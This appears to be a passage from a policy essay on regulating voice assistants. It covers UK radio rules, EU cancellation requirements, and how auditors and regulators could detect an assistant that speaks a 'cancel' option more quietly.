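The UK Media Act 2024 contains rules specifically for voice assistants, though they protect radio stations more than shoppers. When a listener asks a designated assistant for a particular UK station, the assistant has to play it. The assistant's maker can't charge the station for this or insert its own advertising without the station's agreement.

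The rules stop an assistant from playing its maker's own music service when a user asks for a radio station. They do little for a user who just says "play some jazz", because that request doesn't name a station, and they don't cover how an assistant handles a coffee subscription. Still, they show that lawmakers can regulate a spoken request and its result without mentioning buttons or pages.

### Whether rules written for screens miss voice

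De Conca argues that the law often assumes people deal with companies through written text, or at least a display. A recent EU rule supports her point. Since June 2026, traders that sell through an online interface have had to prominently display a function for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period, with an "easily legible" label. It's clear how to do this on a website, but not on a speaker without a screen. The company might have to announce the function after every purchase, or a button in an app might be enough.

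Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that new rules are unnecessary because existing law already addresses the harms. They were discussing digital services in general and had an interest in avoiding more regulation. Their legal argument is still sound, within limits, because the ban on unfair practices applies with or without a screen and the Commission describes the existing directive as a "general safety net".

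De Conca accepts much of this. She calls the existing framework a "sufficient starting point" and asks mainly for guidance on how to apply it to voice. The disagreement is therefore about how much a general ban achieves without detailed rules. A company that wants to follow the law can't tell from "professional diligence" how loudly to say "cancel", and a regulator has to argue the point afresh in every case. An explicit rule on equal volume would help both. Companies could then look for tricks that the rule doesn't mention, such as speaking faster, but the general ban would still be useful against those.

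### Proving what an assistant said

On a website, a customer can screenshot a tiny "cancel" link and send it to a regulator. A customer who didn't hear the word "cancel" from a voice assistant may not know she has anything to report, and she won't learn it from a transcript.

De Conca faced a similar problem in her research. She considered it impossible to list every answer an assistant gives, because replies differ between users and change over time. Instead, she looked for recurring replies in official support material, earlier research and hundreds of Reddit comments. This was enough to identify common patterns, but a court would want to know what one assistant said to one customer on a particular day.

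Audits can fill part of the gap. An auditor could use a synthetic voice to ask an assistant to cancel subscriptions, as researchers did with news questions, then record the replies and measure how loudly the assistant speaks each option. More recordings are needed if the company lowers the volume of an option for only some customers. If it does so for one request in a hundred, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one case is 63% with 100 recordings (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% with 300.

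A company that targets people by their habits is much harder to catch. New test accounts have no history of late-night purchases or abandoned cancellations, so the assistant might never try to steer them. Volunteers could record the assistant's replies at home, but their families and guests would have to agree to be recorded.

An auditor also has to show that the quiet word was likely to affect people's decisions. A laboratory experiment could provide some evidence, but the company may have far better data. If it tried each volume on a random group of customers, its records would show how many in each group cancelled.

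Regulators can demand such records. In the Prime case, the FTC obtained internal messages in which employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". But it had to know what to look for, and it could obtain only what Amazon had kept. A rule requiring companies to keep their voice settings and experiment results for a few years would give investigators records to request even when customers had noticed nothing.
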